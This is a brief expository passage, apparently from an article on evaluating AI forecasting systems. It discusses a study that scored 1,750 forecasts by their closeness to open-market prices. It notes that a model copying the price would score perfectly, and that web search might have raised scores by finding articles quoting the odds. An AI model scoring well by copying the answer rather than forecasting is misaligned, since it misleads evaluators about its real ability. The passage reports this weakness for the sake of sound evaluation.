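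No such score can be computed until the outcomes are known, so researchers are tempted to use the current price instead. Alur and colleagues did this for 1,750 forecasts on open markets, treating closeness to the price as a likely sign of quality, though a model that copied the price would get a perfect score. Their system came much closer to the price with search than without it. Search could have had that effect by improving the system's research or by turning up an article that quoted the odds.
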